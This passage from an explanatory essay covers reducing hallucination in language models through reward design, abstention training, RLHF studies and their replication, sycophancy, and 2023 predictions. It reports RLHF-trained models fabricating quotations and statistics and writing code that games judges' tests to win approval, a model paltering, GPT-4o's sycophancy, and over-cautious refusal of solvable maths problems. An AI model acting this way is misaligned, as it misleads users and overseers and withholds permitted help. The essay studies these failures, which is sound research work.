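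A stronger guarantee, that a model will never state a falsehood about anything, would need a definition of factual error that covers every statement the model could make, but the definition alone would not be enough. The number of times D appears in "DEEPSEEK" is precisely defined, and DeepSeek-V3 still got it wrong. The calculator-and-database system that Kalai and colleagues describe can offer a guarantee because it answers only questions whose answers somebody has already settled.

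### Whether improvements carry over

Chen, Asai and colleagues reported some of the best evidence that training can reduce errors that the reward does not score. Their reward penalised only contradictions, yet the share of unsupported claims also fell. Their model had trained on long answers but also became better at declining short questions. Neither result would be expected if training removed only scored errors. However, another team's rerun found no such reduction in biographies, so the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

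Caution can also carry over to tasks where it does harm. After R-Tuning, a model declined school maths problems it had been able to solve. A model can therefore learn to produce the right label without learning to recognise its own errors.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes errors that a reward for abstaining may not prevent. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident and the surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother. In a modified version, the mother dies, so the surgeon could simply be the father, but models have followed the familiar riddle and answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. Even a large reward for saying "I don't know" would not help when a model doesn't register any doubt about its answer.

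This is a serious limit, but the newsletter makes a stronger claim, that hallucinations are unlikely to decline meaningfully until researchers solve the general problem of unfamiliar questions. The results of abstention training are evidence against that claim. Many wrong answers come with some internal sign of uncertainty, and models can learn to act on it.

Improvement on a scored measure can also come with more errors of other kinds. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A seller palters by saying a fund rose in three of the past four years without mentioning that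 it lost half its value in the other.

A verifier that checks claims one at a time would pass each of the seller's statements. The experiment trained for satisfaction rather than accuracy, so it does not show that factuality training increases paltering. To find out, researchers could reward a model for accurate dates and places, then have people check its quotations, explanations and omissions.

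### Whether improvements survive stronger optimization

Optimization becomes stronger when a model trains for longer or tries more answers before choosing one. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones, and a model that cannot answer a particular question correctly keeps trying until the judge accepts something. Each attempt has a 10% chance of passing. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer rises to 88% within 20 attempts.

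The experiments with deliberately weakened verifiers showed this kind of gap between measured and true reward. Training data can produce a similar reversal without a judge. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

Collecting human comparisons throughout training helps because people can mark down bad behaviour when it appears. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons before training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The method therefore depends on judges who keep watching and can see what has gone wrong.

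A better judge helps more, because optimization causes trouble mainly by exploiting differences between the reward and the goal. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the flawed rewards.

### Whether judges can still tell right from wrong

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known correct results.

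In the reading task, the model received a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question about it with two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with either of two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

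In the programming task, a different model wrote short Python programs. A program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only a few simple tests. It counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34.

The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them.

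| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they had not become careless. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change does not come from a different mix of questions.

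The trained models learned several ways to be persuasive. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. One response defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations and statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In the programming task, their code was harder to read and passed the judges' simple tests. In one example, the trained model's code passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's code.

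Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. If the same is true of other traits, a detector that finds dishonesty that was trained in deliberately may miss dishonesty that arises by accident. That would make it even harder to check whether a model is honest about its aims.

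### What the replication found

The study's setup has since drawn heavy criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code, reran part of the reading experiment and found two problems.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for being correct. The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model in training received only the beginning. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to identify the correct answer. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

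The critics then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and asked it to reason before answering. With the general preference reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When the critics kept Llama 3.1 but shortened its passages and hid them from the reward model again, Llama learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from supplying the full text.

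The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges often lack time to read everything. This is true of many judges, but the paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention these limits. Readers would have assumed that the model could see enough of the passage to answer.

The replication also has gaps. The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. About 28% of their model's answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were. A smaller flaw is that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The critics did not test whether fixing this would change the result.

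The human results still show that a model trained by a judge without the evidence can mislead people who have it. Those people had three minutes with passages that would take a typical reader about 15, so they could look for a quotation but not read everything. But the study no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. The study and the replication together suggest that labels can work when the judge can see the relevant evidence. Facts are an easy case because they meet this condition.

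Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet when the judge gives a rating. *RLHS* (2025) studied conversations in which a model acts as a consultant and the user then makes a decision. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation often misrepresented how useful the advice turned out to be, and training on them made the model worse at serving users' goals. For example, a buyer who is wrongly told that a cheap camera is waterproof may rate the advice highly in the shop, but not after dropping the camera in a lake. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences before asking for a rating. This gives the judge an outside check, although its reliability depends on the quality of the simulation.

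### Why "Certainly" is easier to fix

Some chatbots used to begin too many replies with "Certainly", an example that Kalai and colleagues take from an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argue that a developer could fix this problem with a single test. Dropping the word hardly affects a model's score on other tests. Abstaining, by contrast, loses points on most of the tests that developers care about.

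The formula for the confidence threshold shows how large the difference is. Suppose a share *s* of the tests deduct *L* points for a wrong answer, the others deduct nothing, and all tests count equally. If the model cannot tell which kind of test it is taking, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − *s*(1 − *p*)*L*

The effective penalty is therefore *sL*, and the confidence threshold is *sL*/(1 + *sL*). If one test in ten deducts a point for each wrong answer, the effective penalty is 0.1 and the threshold is about 9%, so a model that is 10% sure should still guess. To raise the threshold to 75%, that one test would have to deduct 30 points, or all ten would have to deduct three.

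A model that can tell the tests apart could follow each test's scoring rule, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for wrong answers. In ordinary conversation, where nobody states a penalty, the model would probably do whatever its training rewarded most often.

### Conflict or lack of definition

For short factual questions, conflict between rewards seems to matter more than the lack of a definition. When Wei and colleagues replaced a right-or-wrong reward with three rewards, Llama's wrong answers fell by about half when it had documents to consult. The standard for judging an answer correct stayed the same, and only the penalty for a wrong answer changed. Similarly, any judge would agree that a model should not read values off a missing chart, but in OpenAI's missing-chart case, a strict answer format left GPT-5.2 no way to say that the chart wasn't there.

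For long answers, however, the error rate in Song and colleagues' human study was many times higher when every unsupported claim counted as an error than when only contradicted claims did. Even after removing every competing reward, a developer would still have to decide which of these rates to reduce.

The two problems can also look alike. OpenAI's guidance ranks a wrong answer below no answer without specifying how much worse it is. Even a perfect definition of factual error would not settle that, because it depends on how much a user loses from a mistake and gains from an answer.

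### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is also hard to define, because a model that praises a good essay or agrees with a correct user is doing nothing wrong. But a developer can build a proxy without settling every case, for example by submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the marks. A large difference suggests flattery, even if nobody knows what mark the essay deserves. A model that flatters everyone equally could still pass this test.

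The greater difficulty is that the person judging a response may like its flaw. People generally dislike an invented birthday once they discover it, but they may never look for a reason to object to undeserved praise. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed responses when these are sycophantic. Training a model for human approval therefore pushes it towards sycophancy.

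In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. Its usual tests had shown good results, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward in training and reported that sycophantic responses had fallen by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o.

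OpenAI made sycophancy worse and then better within months by changing rewards, without a new theory of flattery. This supports the view that judges can target a loosely defined property, as long as somebody measures it and no stronger reward works against it. But OpenAI evaluated the improvement itself, so the result does not show that users now get the criticism they need.

### Predictions from 2023

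In 2023, prominent researchers disagreed about whether this kind of training would work. Turing Post's *Large language models are making things up* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected reinforcement learning with human feedback to reduce and eventually eliminate hallucinations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought feedback alone would not be enough and that the models needed a different architecture. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. In an August article for the Associated Press whose headline included "This isn't fixable", O'Brien (2023) reported that some experts doubted the problem would ever disappear.

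Suleyman's prediction that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated" was too strong, though it comes closest to being true for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with search. By December 2025, according to Aigazine, fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims in those conversations were wrong. But even the best system with search still often failed on HalluHard's difficult questions.

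Sutskever was right that reinforcement learning could teach a model to hallucinate less, but human approval was not the most useful reward. In an experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a reward for general quality increased hallucination, while rewards based on checking facts reduced it. No developer has eliminated hallucination in a general-purpose chatbot.

LeCun made several claims, and they have held up differently. An attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), record him as saying that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, cannot be made factual. He stated a more careful version in tweets reposted on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"). If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off every correct path, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

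(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time. Reducing *e* to 0.01% would raise that to 90%. LeCun accepts that training can lower *e*, but says it can never eliminate the problem.

Errors have so far become rarer without disappearing, which fits this weaker claim but gives less support to his explanation. The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that a model cannot recover from a mistake. But models that reason before answering can sometimes detect and correct an error, and a short "I don't know" avoids the risk of a long answer. Kalai and colleagues also reject writing one word at a time as the cause, pointing out that people speak one word at a time too. In their theory, errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it generates words.

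According to the notes, LeCun also predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models five years later, in 2028. In early 2025, AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reported that he expected a new architecture within three to five years, and that he now said nobody would use the current models as the central component of an AI system. That moves the deadline to between 2028 and 2030, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

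### Setting standards through institutions

If no rule can decide every case in advance, an institution can decide disputed cases as they arise, as Evans and colleagues propose in *Truthful AI*. They suggest that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be wrong. Institutions would test systems before release and judge their statements afterwards, and the standard could become stricter as the technology improved.

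The law handles careless driving in much the same way. No statute lists every careless manoeuvre, but courts can still decide whether a driver took reasonable care. In the Brandt example, a model would probably be negligent if it guessed 1931 even though its answers varied when the question was repeated. It might not be negligent if it copied 1931 from a normally reliable obituary, although a reader would be equally misinformed. The standard therefore requires reasonable checking rather than perfect knowledge, and the institution decides what counts as reasonable.

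Someone still has to resolve contested cases, such as the death toll of a war, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship or propaganda. Developers can ignore a private leaderboard, which could reduce that danger but also makes the leaderboard weaker. Kalai and colleagues rely on such leaderboards to adopt penalties for wrong answers. The Algorithmic Bridge asks why companies in a competitive market would accept a new scoring system that highlights their products' flaws.
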